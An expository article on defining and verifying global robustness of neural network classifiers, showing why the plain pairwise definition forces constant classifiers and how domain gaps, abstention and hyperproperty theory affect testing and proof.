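# Global robustness of classifiers: agreement between predictions on nearby inputs

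## Classifiers, distances and robustness at a single input

Global robustness is a property of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as images into digits or sensor readings into "alarm" and "no alarm". In its simplest form, it requires that any two nearby inputs in the domain get the same answer. The subject belongs to neural network verification, where researchers try to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement. Most work in that field concerns a narrower property, local robustness, which applies only to the surroundings of one chosen input. A draft ISO standard from 2022 makes a similar distinction, applying local robustness to specific regions of the input space and global robustness to the whole of it, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024). Researchers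 largely share one definition of local robustness, but the survey found no agreement on how to define global robustness.

### From an input to a class

An input x is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the list has 784 entries, each a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one number per class from this list, called the score (or logit), and its prediction, F(x), is the class with the highest score. If the scores for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the prediction is cat. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines image classifiers this way.

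Raw scores have no fixed scale, so many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmaxᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest value, here 66.5%, is called the confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense. The values look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the classifier is right.

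Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence without the softmax, as the gap between the highest score and the second highest. This gap determines the softmax confidence only when there are two classes. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both have a gap of 1, but their softmax confidences are 66.5% and 57.6%, because the third class takes a larger share in the second case.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If the scores vary continuously, the top two are equal on the boundary, so the softmax confidence there can't exceed 50%.

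A very small classifier shows all of this at once. Its input is a single number x, class A has the score x, and class B has the score 0. The prediction is A when x is positive and B when x is negative, and the decision boundary is the single point x = 0. (At 0 itself the scores tie and some rule has to break the tie; it doesn't matter which.) The softmax gives class A the value e^x / (e^x + 1), so the confidence in whichever class wins is

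1 / (1 + e^(−|x|))

This is 50% at the boundary and rises towards 100% on both sides. It reaches 75% when e^(−|x|) = 1/3, or |x| = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

| Input x | Scores (A, B) | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 0) | B | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | (0.05, 0) | A | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | A | 62.2% |
| 1.10 | (1.10, 0) | A | 75.0% |
| 3 | (3, 0) | A | 95.3% |

This classifier will be called the line example.

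### Networks of switches

Real classifiers compute their scores in layers. Most of the proofs discussed later deal with ReLU networks, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the result of the addition is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged and is called on; if it is negative, the unit outputs 0 and is called off. When the set of units that are on is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it is a linear function, which is easy to reason about.

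Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = z₁ + z₂

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the units have the values 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The first unit is stable, meaning that it never switches off, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative on this domain. The second is unstable because it is on when x₁ > x₂ and off when x₁ < x₂. The network therefore equals the linear function 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and the linear function x₁ + x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂, so a proof about it needs two cases.

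Larger networks are hard to verify because of the number of cases. With n units, a naive proof may have to split into 2ⁿ sub-problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*, which introduced the verifier of that name. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 units each, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical verifiers avoid checking every case because many units are stable on the region in question or never need a split.

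The line example is also a ReLU network, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). One unit is active when x > 0 and the other when x < 0.

### Distances and balls

"Close" needs a measure of distance. Two are standard. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line one: square the differences between corresponding entries, add them up, take the root. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference. Take the inputs (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). The entries differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so

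L2 distance = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

L∞ distance = max(0.3, 0.4) = 0.4

The ball of radius ε around a centre is the set of all inputs at distance at most ε from it. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. At ε = 0.45, the second point above lies inside the L∞ ball around the first but outside the L2 ball. In one dimension the two distances are equal, so both balls of radius 0.2 around 0.5 are the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

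The choice of distance matters much more in high dimensions. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of 0.28, so a value of ε means little unless the distance is specified. Neither distance captures everything a person would call a small change. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can alter many pixels by a lot, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define neighbourhoods by brightness, rotation and similar operations. The definitions below carry over to those neighbourhoods with little change.

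### Robustness around one input

Fix an input x₀ and a radius ε. The classifier F is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x₀)

where ‖x − x₀‖ stands for the distance in use. An input x that breaks the condition, one inside the ball but with a different class, is an adversarial example for x₀. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, define the term this way, as a counterexample to local robustness. The name suggests an attacker, but the definition needs none; sensor noise can produce such an input as well.

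The definition compares predictions only with each other, not with the correct class, so a network that labels a picture of a cat "truck", and every other input in the ball "truck" too, is locally robust at that picture. Other authors use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for a correctly classified input that a small change turns into an error, so it's worth checking which sense a result relies on.

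Testing points in the ball can find an adversarial example but can't rule one out, because the ball contains infinitely many points. Verification means proving that there is none. In the line example with x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, class A's lowest score in the ball is 0.3, which is above B's score of 0, so the classifier predicts A throughout the ball. In general, the line example is locally robust at x₀ whenever |x₀| is greater than ε. Verifying a large network also means showing that the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the ball, but this is harder because many units can switch on or off inside it.

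*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical instance in this annual competition for verifiers as one network, one image, one ε and a time limit. A tool can prove that the network is robust at that image, return a counterexample, or run out of time. Either answer earns 10 points if correct and loses 150 if wrong, while a timeout earns nothing. Because verifiers can time out, a network proved robust at 60 of 100 images may well be robust at more.

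One can also look for the largest ε at which the classifier is robust, called the local robustness radius. A proof of robustness at some ε gives a lower bound on this radius, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound. Katz and colleagues tested one of the aircraft networks at five arbitrary inputs, with five values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 in the L∞ distance. At the first input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at 0.05 and above and proved there were none at 0.025, so the radius lies between those two values. At the fifth, it proved robustness for all five values, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. Computing radii has since become routine on small problems. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes them to a precision of 0.001 for 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

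All of these proofs share a limitation: they usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of verification for deployed networks, calls the exact version the theoretical network. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary may or may not count as valid, depending on numerical details of how the network is run, and the organisers fixed one software version to decide such cases. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong on one benchmark built around rounding errors.

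### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose someone proves that the classifier in the line example is robust at the inputs −1, 0.5 and 3 with ε = 0.2. In use, the classifier then receives the input 0.05. It predicts A there but B at −0.1, which is only 0.15 away, so it is not robust at 0.05. The three proofs are still correct, but they don't cover this input.

Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point with a trained model. They fitted a classifier that takes a single number as input to five training points. Its boundary is at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. The model is robust at every training point for ε below roughly 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any positive ε. They also call competition results that report networks as robust "necessarily incorrect". This goes too far, because a proof of robustness at 0.7 is correct for that input, and the error lies in reading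 it as a claim about the whole classifier.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give three reasons to doubt that testing more inputs can establish global robustness: the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover it in practice, robustness in some neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others, and each check takes time. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, covering all grey images of 784 pixels with L∞ balls of radius 0.1 takes 5 balls along each dimension, or 5⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁵⁴⁸) in total. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the usual substitute for such a description is the set of balls around the inputs in a test set.

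How well that substitute works seems to depend on the data. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, and ten more on images of the surface of Mars, labelled for frost. They ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, with up to five minutes for each image. They then split the images into two halves and measured how closely the networks' numbers of proofs on one half correlated with those on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but fell as low as 31.1% on the Mars images. Noise could partly explain the weak correlation, since there were only ten Mars networks and they differed less from one another than the MNIST networks did. Still, a correlation that low gives little reason to expect a network that scores best on one list of images to keep its advantage on new ones.

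The remaining option is to give up the list and verify each input when it arrives, which does cover the inputs met in use. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) consider this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and object that it takes too much time and memory. Most methods took several orders of magnitude longer than the prediction, and on moderately large networks they ran for minutes or hours before timing out, or ran out of memory. Verifiers and hardware have since become faster, but five minutes an image is still far too slow for a camera in a moving car. Speed also doesn't help with an input like 0.05 in the line example, where the check correctly fails and the system needs some rule for what to do next.

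## Agreement across all pairs of nearby inputs, and why only constant classifiers achieve it

One way to cover inputs that nobody tested is to drop the fixed centre x₀ and let both inputs vary. A classifier F meets the plain pairwise definition of global robustness at ε if

for all x and x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′)

Feng, Chen and colleagues state the condition in this form in *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018), and Athavale and colleagues give it as the general definition. A violating pair is two inputs at most ε apart that the classifier assigns to different classes.

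The definition is equivalent to local robustness at every point of the domain, because for any fixed x, the condition on x′ is local robustness at x. If local robustness fails at even one input, the classifier is not globally robust.

Local robustness compares each point of a ball with the centre, so the two inputs are at most ε apart. A different requirement is that any two points of the ball agree with each other, and those can be 2ε apart. For example, the ball of radius 0.2 around 0.5 contains 0.3 and 0.7. For classes, the two requirements on a given ball are equivalent, because two points that both agree with the centre also agree with each other. This would not hold for a requirement that allows some slack, since two scores that each differ from the centre's by 0.1 can differ from each other by 0.2. Agreement at distance ε therefore forces agreement between some inputs at distance 2ε,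 which is why only constant classifiers can agree across all pairs of nearby inputs.

### Small steps add up

Any two greyscale images of 784 pixels, x and y, differ by at most 1 in each pixel. Ten equal steps can therefore turn x into y, each changing no pixel by more than 0.1. If ε is 0.1 in the L∞ distance, the definition requires the image after each step to have the same class as the one before it. So y has the same class as x, and since x and y were arbitrary, the classifier gives every image the same class.

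The same walk works in any domain that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If x and y are a distance d apart, the walk takes d/ε steps, rounded up. The walk can also bend, which extends the result to any connected domain. Let R be the set of all inputs reachable from x in steps of at most ε without leaving the domain. Any input within ε of a member of R also belongs to R. If R left out some inputs, each would be more than ε from every member of R, and the domain would split into two separate pieces. A connected domain can't be split this way, so R is the whole domain and the classifier is constant.

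For convex domains, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, doubling gives a second proof. Suppose the classifier satisfies the definition at ε, and take x and x′ at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 lies in the domain, at most ε from each of them. Hence F(x) = F(m) = F(x′), so the classifier also satisfies the definition at 2ε. Repeating the argument gives 4ε, 8ε and so on. Starting from 0.1, four doublings reach 1.6, which is more than the largest L∞ distance between two images. Starting from one billionth takes thirty doublings. A smaller ε therefore doesn't make the definition easier to satisfy.

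Choosing a different ε for each input doesn't help either. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) proves that a classifier on a box of inputs is continuous only if it is constant. A classifier is continuous if every input has some ball around it, however small, on which the class stays the same. The set of inputs in each class would then be open, but a box is connected, so it can't be a union of two or more disjoint, non-empty open sets.

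In the line example, moving from 0.5 towards −1 in steps of 0.2 gives the inputs 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The classifier predicts A at the first three and B at −0.1, so 0.1 and −0.1 form a violating pair. For any other ε, ε/2 and −ε/2 form one too. Every input strictly between −ε and ε belongs to some violating pair. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.02 narrows this strip from 0.4 to 0.04 but can't eliminate it, and retraining the classifier would only move the strip along with the boundary.

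Early papers describe the obstacle as practical. Feng and colleagues call global robustness "almost impossible" because most networks have adversarial examples, which leaves open that better training might remove them. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues call verifying it intractable. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state more accurately that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the direct extension of local robustness, because some inputs always lie close to the decision boundary.

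### Domains with gaps

Both proofs need a chain of permitted inputs, so they fail when a gap wider than ε splits the domain. If we remove all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 from the line example, the closest inputs with different classes are −0.5 and 0.5, at distance 1. The classifier then satisfies the definition for every ε below 1 while still using both classes. In general, we can divide the domain into groups, where two inputs are in the same group if steps of at most ε connect them. A classifier satisfies the definition exactly when it is constant on each group.

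Discrete inputs have such gaps only when ε is smaller than the spacing between values. An ordinary digital image allows 256 values per pixel, spaced 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. If ε is smaller than that, no two different images count as close, so every classifier passes. But at ε = 1/255, a walk of at most 255 steps connects any image to any other, so only constant classifiers pass. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about categorical features, such as occupation, when the distance is the number of features that differ. Every classifier passes if ε is below 1, but only constant classifiers pass if ε is 1 or more, provided that every combination of values is a permitted input.

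A more promising idea is to keep only realistic inputs. Photographs of cats and trucks may be so different that no chain of small changes connects them without passing through unrealistic images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of the photo collection ImageNet. For each image, they measured the L∞ distance to the nearest image with a different label.

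| Collection | Smallest gap, test to training images | Smallest gap between classes, training images | Usual ε in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and a few duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN, these were three of the 73,257 images. All the gaps are more than twice the usual ε.

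Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both robust and accurate when there is such a gap. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign every input to the class with the nearest member. An input less than r away from a real cat is more than r away from every other class, so the classifier labels it "cat". This classifier still has decision boundaries with violating pairs around them, but they lie in the empty space between the classes.

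In this theorem, only one input of each pair must be real, and the other can be anything nearby. Under the plain definition on a restricted domain, both must be real. Suppose the real inputs in the line example are −1, 0.5 and 3. If both members of a pair must be real, the classifier satisfies the definition for every ε below 1.5, the distance from −1 to 0.5. If only one must be real, it passes only for ε below 0.5, the distance from the input 0.5 to the boundary. Moving the boundary to −0.25, halfway between −1 and 0.5, raises the limit to 0.75. No classifier that separates these two inputs can do better, because 0.75 is half the gap between them.

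### How far apart are the classes really?

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) later found the same smallest gap, 0.212, across CIFAR-10's training and test images in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. They note that large gaps are expected for images because the L∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences. On a data set with only two features, they measured a gap of 0.008. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are typically separated by a non-zero distance under several measures. This is weak evidence that the gap is larger than the ε in use, because any finite data set has a non-zero gap unless it contains identical inputs with different labels.

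A gap between classes also doesn't ensure that the members of one class lie close together. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image in well-separated data can still be nearer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. A robust classifier exists for such data, but a nearest-neighbour rule trained on a sample may misclassify that image.

The bigger difficulty is that a collection of images is only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect robustness and accuracy on the underlying distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. If the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) treats this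 rate as a limit on provable robustness. The paper says that the limit would be less severe for separated data but is still worth calculating.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give more direct evidence that the measured gaps overstate the distance between classes. They tried to turn each of 100 MNIST digits into an image that people would read as a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on the new digit. With a limit of 0.4, changes made partly by hand succeeded 88% of the time and automatic ones 37%. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 26% and 21%. So there are readable digits of different classes within 0.3 of each other, although the closest two digits of different classes in MNIST are 0.737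 apart.

This limits the usefulness of Yang and colleagues' theorem. Half of MNIST's gap is about 0.37, so their classifier keeps the original label throughout a ball of radius 0.3, and it is wrong on any images there that people now read as another digit. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in a trained model with a proven accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, which agreed with people on only 12% of their hand-made images. Their result does not show that images from different classes come within the usual ε of 0.1, which is well below these values.

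### Writing down the meaningful inputs

The set of all meaningful images usually can't serve as the domain for a proof, because a proof needs an exact description of the set and there usually isn't one. It would otherwise be the natural choice if the sample is too small and the full box of images too large. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use the example of a car that must detect pedestrians. Any grid of pixel values is an image, but no one can specify which grids show a street with people in it. A program that could identify the pedestrians in any image without error would already solve the problem the network was meant to solve. Tramèr and colleagues prove something similar about distances. A distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would yield a perfect classifier, so constructing it is as hard as the original task.

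Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose defining the domain with a simulator, which turns a list of parameters (positions, weather, lighting) into an image. The permitted inputs are all the images the simulator can produce. This domain is precise but doesn't necessarily have gaps. If the image changes continuously as a simulated pedestrian leaves the frame, the images form a connected path from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", and the walk from the constancy proof applies to it. Their method avoids this problem because it checks the network's answer against the simulator's parameters and doesn't require the network to give nearby images the same answer.

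*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) checks agreement only among the inputs that the classifier receives while it is running. A classifier that satisfies the global definition passes this check on every sequence of inputs. Passing on one sequence doesn't show that a classifier satisfies the definition, because two nearby inputs on which it disagrees may not have arrived. The line example passes on the sequence −1, 0.5, 3.

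### Fairness and categorical features

Data about people often have gaps between possible values. Occupation, for example, is a category, and no small change leads from nurse to pilot. Verifiers for individual fairness, which requires that similar people get the same decision, work with such data.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) starts from a strict definition, under which two people who differ in a protected feature, such as race, and match in everything else must receive the same decision. Many useful classifiers satisfy this, including every classifier that ignores the protected features, because a chain of such pairs never changes any other feature, such as income. The paper also offers a relaxed version in which other features may differ slightly, for example age by five years. Chains of pairs can then link people of all ages. Someone aged 30 in one group must get the same decision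 as someone aged 35 in another, who must get the same decision as someone aged 40 in the first group, and so on. If every numerical feature has some tolerance, the decision can depend only on unprotected categorical features.

In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) set a tolerance for each feature. In their experiments, they divide the inputs into one partition for each combination of categorical values and report the percentage of partitions without a violating pair.

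Athavale and colleagues object that this approach never treats inputs in different partitions as close, so it misses violations between them. They also object that it counts every change of class within a partition as a violation, so a change in continuous features alone is never allowed to change the prediction. They conclude that both tools suit fairness but not robustness.

The first objection applies better to Khedr and Shoukry's percentage than to Fairify, whose definition compares people across protected categories. Athavale and colleagues also describe the partitions as a way to avoid comparing inputs near a boundary, but Biswas and Rajan say they partition because more of the network's units stay off in a smaller region, and removing those units makes the proof easier.

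The second objection is correct, and it follows from applying the constancy proof to each partition separately. If numerical features vary continuously and have positive tolerances, a partition has no violating pair only when everyone in it gets the same decision. A lender's model could then distinguish applicants by occupation but not by income. Khedr and Shoukry's guarantee for their training method has an even stricter condition. It applies when an upper bound on the difference between the network's outputs, taken over all pairs of inputs in the domain, reaches zero, which only a constant network can achieve. They note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

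### Does this make claims of robustness false?

Izza and Marques-Silva draw the most sweeping conclusions from the plain definition. They take two inputs with different classes and follow the line between them to a point where the class changes. Inputs of another class lie arbitrarily close to that point, so the classifier isn't locally robust there for any positive ε. They infer that a non-constant classifier on real-valued features is never globally robust, that nobody can certify it as robust, and that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so".

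The first inference is sound if, as they assume, every combination of feature values is a possible input. The last inference repeats the mistake they made in judging competition results, because a proof of local robustness concerns only the specific input for which it was made.

Their argument about certification depends on a definition they quote from the literature, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if "for any input" one can guarantee a constant prediction in some region around it. Taken literally, this is impossible for inputs on the decision boundary. But Zhou and colleagues observe that boundaries typically have zero volume, so a method could still find some positive radius for almost every input. Requiring a fixed radius ε is more demanding, because the inputs within ε of the boundary form a strip with positive volume. In the line example, if inputs range from −10 to 10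 and ε is 0.2, the strip covers 2% of that range. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the use and on how often real inputs fall in the strip, which the plain definition doesn't take into account.

Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that only realistic inputs matter. They answer that any estimate of the input distribution rests on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, that unlikely inputs can still occur, and that there is no clear way to build a distribution into the tools that produce proofs. These are good reasons to doubt an absolute guarantee based on a distribution, but not to doubt an explicitly probabilistic claim. The arguments also don't apply to a domain with explicit constraints, a case the two leave to future work. If the constraints open a gap between the classes, the line between two inputs on opposite sides of it leaves the domain, and the proof no longer works.

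The experiments covered 13 binarized neural networks (networks whose units output only two values), eight for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. A solver searched for two inputs that differed in a single feature but were classified differently, and then for two such inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.62 for MNIST or 0.07 for CIFAR-10, just above the spacing of the networks' discretised inputs. It found a violating pair every time, in between 0.13 seconds and just under three minutes, whether or not the network had been trained against adversarial examples. At these distances, only a constant network would have passed. The search times are informative, but the test result can't help anyone choose between two networks. To be useful for that, a definition has to allow some disagreement near the boundary, for instance by letting the classifier abstain there or by ignoring predictions made with low confidence.

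## Why a single output cannot reveal a violation

Every definition of global robustness, strict or relaxed, compares a classifier's predictions with each other. Suppose a tester gives the input x to a classifier F and receives the class c. This one observation can never show that F violates the plain pairwise definition.

Let G be the classifier that answers c for every input. G gives the same answer as F at x, and it has no violating pairs because its answer never changes. A test that uses only x and c can't distinguish F from G. If it reported a violation in F, it would also report one in G, and that report would be false. So a test without false alarms can never report a violation from a single output.

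Looking at the scores doesn't help. At the input 0.05, the line example gives the scores (0.05, 0) and a confidence of 51.2%. This suggests that a boundary is near, but a constant classifier that returns (0.05, 0) for every input would give the same output. More observations don't help either if they all have the same class, since a constant classifier could also give that class every time. The proof covers every definition that constant classifiers satisfy, including the relaxed ones that permit abstention or small changes in score.

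One output can't establish robustness either, because a classifier that outputs c at x may output another class right beside it. To do better, the tester must know something about the network's internals. For example, one output together with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the scores can change, may prove that no other class occurs within ε of x and so rule out violations there. If the proof fails, the tester still doesn't know whether a violation exists.

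### Properties of runs and properties of systems

The distinction between facts about one run and facts about several comes from computer security. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a system as the set of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an inspector can judge each run separately.

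A safety property is a trace property whose violations show up after finitely many steps and can't be undone. Formally, if a trace breaks the property, it has a finite beginning such that every trace with the same beginning also breaks it. In the file example, this beginning is everything up to and including the forbidden write.

Some requirements can't be checked one run at a time. For example, whether the mean response time is below one second depends on all the runs together, so a single slow run doesn't show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems, each represented as a set of traces. A hyperproperty is k-safety if, for every system that violates it, the finite beginnings of at most k runs are enough to prove the violation, meaning that any other system with runs that begin the same way also violates it. Their example is a system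 that stores a secret in k shares and must never output all of them across its runs. When k = 1, k-safety is ordinary safety.

Athavale and colleagues define a neural network's trace as the values in each layer, from input to output. A deterministic network's trace depends only on its input, so when studying robustness we can treat the trace as the pair (x, F(x)).

Local robustness is an ordinary safety property if the class at the centre is known in advance. Take the line example with x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. The class at 0.5 is A, so the requirement is that every input from −0.1 to 1.1 gets class A, and the single output B at −0.05 violates it. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a local requirement has a fixed reference point and a global one does not. The class at x₀ also came from running the classifier, but someone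 did that run beforehand and wrote the result into the requirement. Otherwise, showing a violation of local robustness also takes two runs. This may be why Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, count robustness to small pixel changes as 2-safety, while Athavale and colleagues treat local robustness as ordinary safety.

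The plain pairwise definition is a 2-safety property under either reading. If a classifier F violates it, F assigns different classes to two inputs x and x′ at most ε apart, and every classifier that assigns those same classes to x and x′ violates it too. By the proof above, one run is never enough to reveal a violation.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a system satisfying a k-safety property still satisfies it after losing some of its runs. For classifiers, this means that removing inputs from the domain can never create a violation. By contrast, no finite set of runs can refute a limit on mean response time, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down. If inputs vary continuously, the same is true of a limit on how often predictions on nearby inputs disagree, since any finite number of observed disagreements could make up a share of zero. Testers can estimate this share,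 but they can't be certain that it exceeds the limit.

### What a second output adds

If a classifier assigns two inputs the same class, that does not show whether it is globally robust. If it assigns them different classes and they are at most ε apart, they are a violating pair. If the classes differ but the inputs are further apart, the conclusion depends on the definition of robustness and the domain.

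Under the plain definition on a connected domain, only constant classifiers are robust, so two outputs with different classes prove that a violating pair exists somewhere. This holds even if the inputs are as different as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. On a convex domain, the tester can find such a pair with a few more outputs by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends get different classes. In the line example, −1 gets class B and 0.5 gets class A. With ε = 0.2, the next midpoints are −0.25 (B), 0.125 (A) and −0.0625 (B). The last two are 0.1875 apart, so they form a violating pair.

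The inference can fail if the domain has a gap wider than ε between the two inputs. If the classifier may abstain, different classes at inputs more than ε apart do not prove a violation, even on a connected domain. In Boetius and Leue's definition, two inputs at most ε apart must get the same class unless the classifier abstains (answers ⊥) on at least one of them. Given any finite list of observed outputs in which inputs with different classes are more than ε apart, let H be the classifier that repeats the observed answers at those inputs and abstains everywhere else. For any two inputs at most ε apart, either H abstains on at least one, or both are on the list and have the same class. H is therefore robust, and it agrees with every observation.

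H would be useless in practice, but the argument doesn't depend on such an extreme case. Suppose the classifier in the line example instead abstains on inputs from −0.1 to 0.1 and answers as before elsewhere. It still predicts B at −1 and A at 0.5, and it is robust at ε = 0.2 because inputs on opposite sides of the interval are more than 0.2 apart.

Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels lie much further apart than the usual ε. If a classifier labels all these images correctly, its outputs on the entire set can't reveal a violation of the definition with abstention, so the tester has to create new inputs close to the existing ones.

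The definition that Athavale and colleagues propose lies between these two cases. It requires every input that the classifier labels with high confidence to have the same class as all inputs within ε. Suppose two inputs in a convex domain get different classes with high confidence and are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of each, so the definition would require it to have both classes. Two confident outputs can therefore prove a violation when their inputs are up to 2ε apart, but the midpoint's output is needed to tell which input disagrees with it.

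### Comparing predictions with the correct answer

The one-output proof does not work for definitions that refer to the correct answer, because a constant classifier generally violates them. Under such a definition, one output and a known label can reveal an error.

Terminology is a trap here. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the 2026 release of the company's MATLAB software, uses "global stability" for a comparison between outputs and "global robustness" for a comparison with the truth. Write f(x) for the network's scores and y(x) for the correct output. For all x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the two properties require

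global stability: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ η

global robustness: ‖f(x) − y(x′)‖ ≤ η

Most of the verification literature would call the first of these a form of global robustness. The second can fail at a single input, because setting x′ = x requires f(x) to lie within η of the correct output y(x). MathWorks describes a robust network as both stable and correct, but the formulas don't quite match this description. The second formula guarantees stability only to within 2η rather than η, since f(x) and f(x′) can lie on opposite sides of y(x), each η away from it. MathWorks also cautions against applying the formulas to class labels and suggests using the scores.

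The same example shows that a proof, like a test, has to cover pairs of inputs. It divides the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance network into 248,832 cells and checks whether the class is constant in each. The tool proved this for 35.5% of the cells and left the rest undecided. Neighbouring cells share a boundary, so a proof for every cell would mean that the network gives the same class everywhere. Scores may vary within a cell, so pairs in neighbouring cells need separate treatment. If the scores change by at most η within each cell, those of two close inputs in neighbouring cells can still differ by up to 2η. MathWorks therefore proposes adding copies of the grid shifted by half a cell, so that any two sufficiently close inputs share a cell in at least one copy. But the published code shifts each copy by a whole cell, which reproduces cells of the original grid, so its final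 bound doesn't cover the pairs that the extra grids were meant to catch.

Learning theorists make a similar distinction. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts three definitions by what they compare F(x′) with, where x′ is a slightly changed version of the original input x. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses different names for two of them. Here y(x) is the correct class.

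| Definition | x′ counts against the classifier if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | F(x′) ≠ F(x) | two outputs |
| Corrupted instance, or constant-in-the-ball | F(x′) ≠ y(x) | one output and the label of x |
| Error region, or exact-in-the-ball | F(x′) ≠ y(x′) | one output and the label of x′ |

Each definition yields a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn x has such an x′ within distance ε. Only the first row concerns violating pairs.

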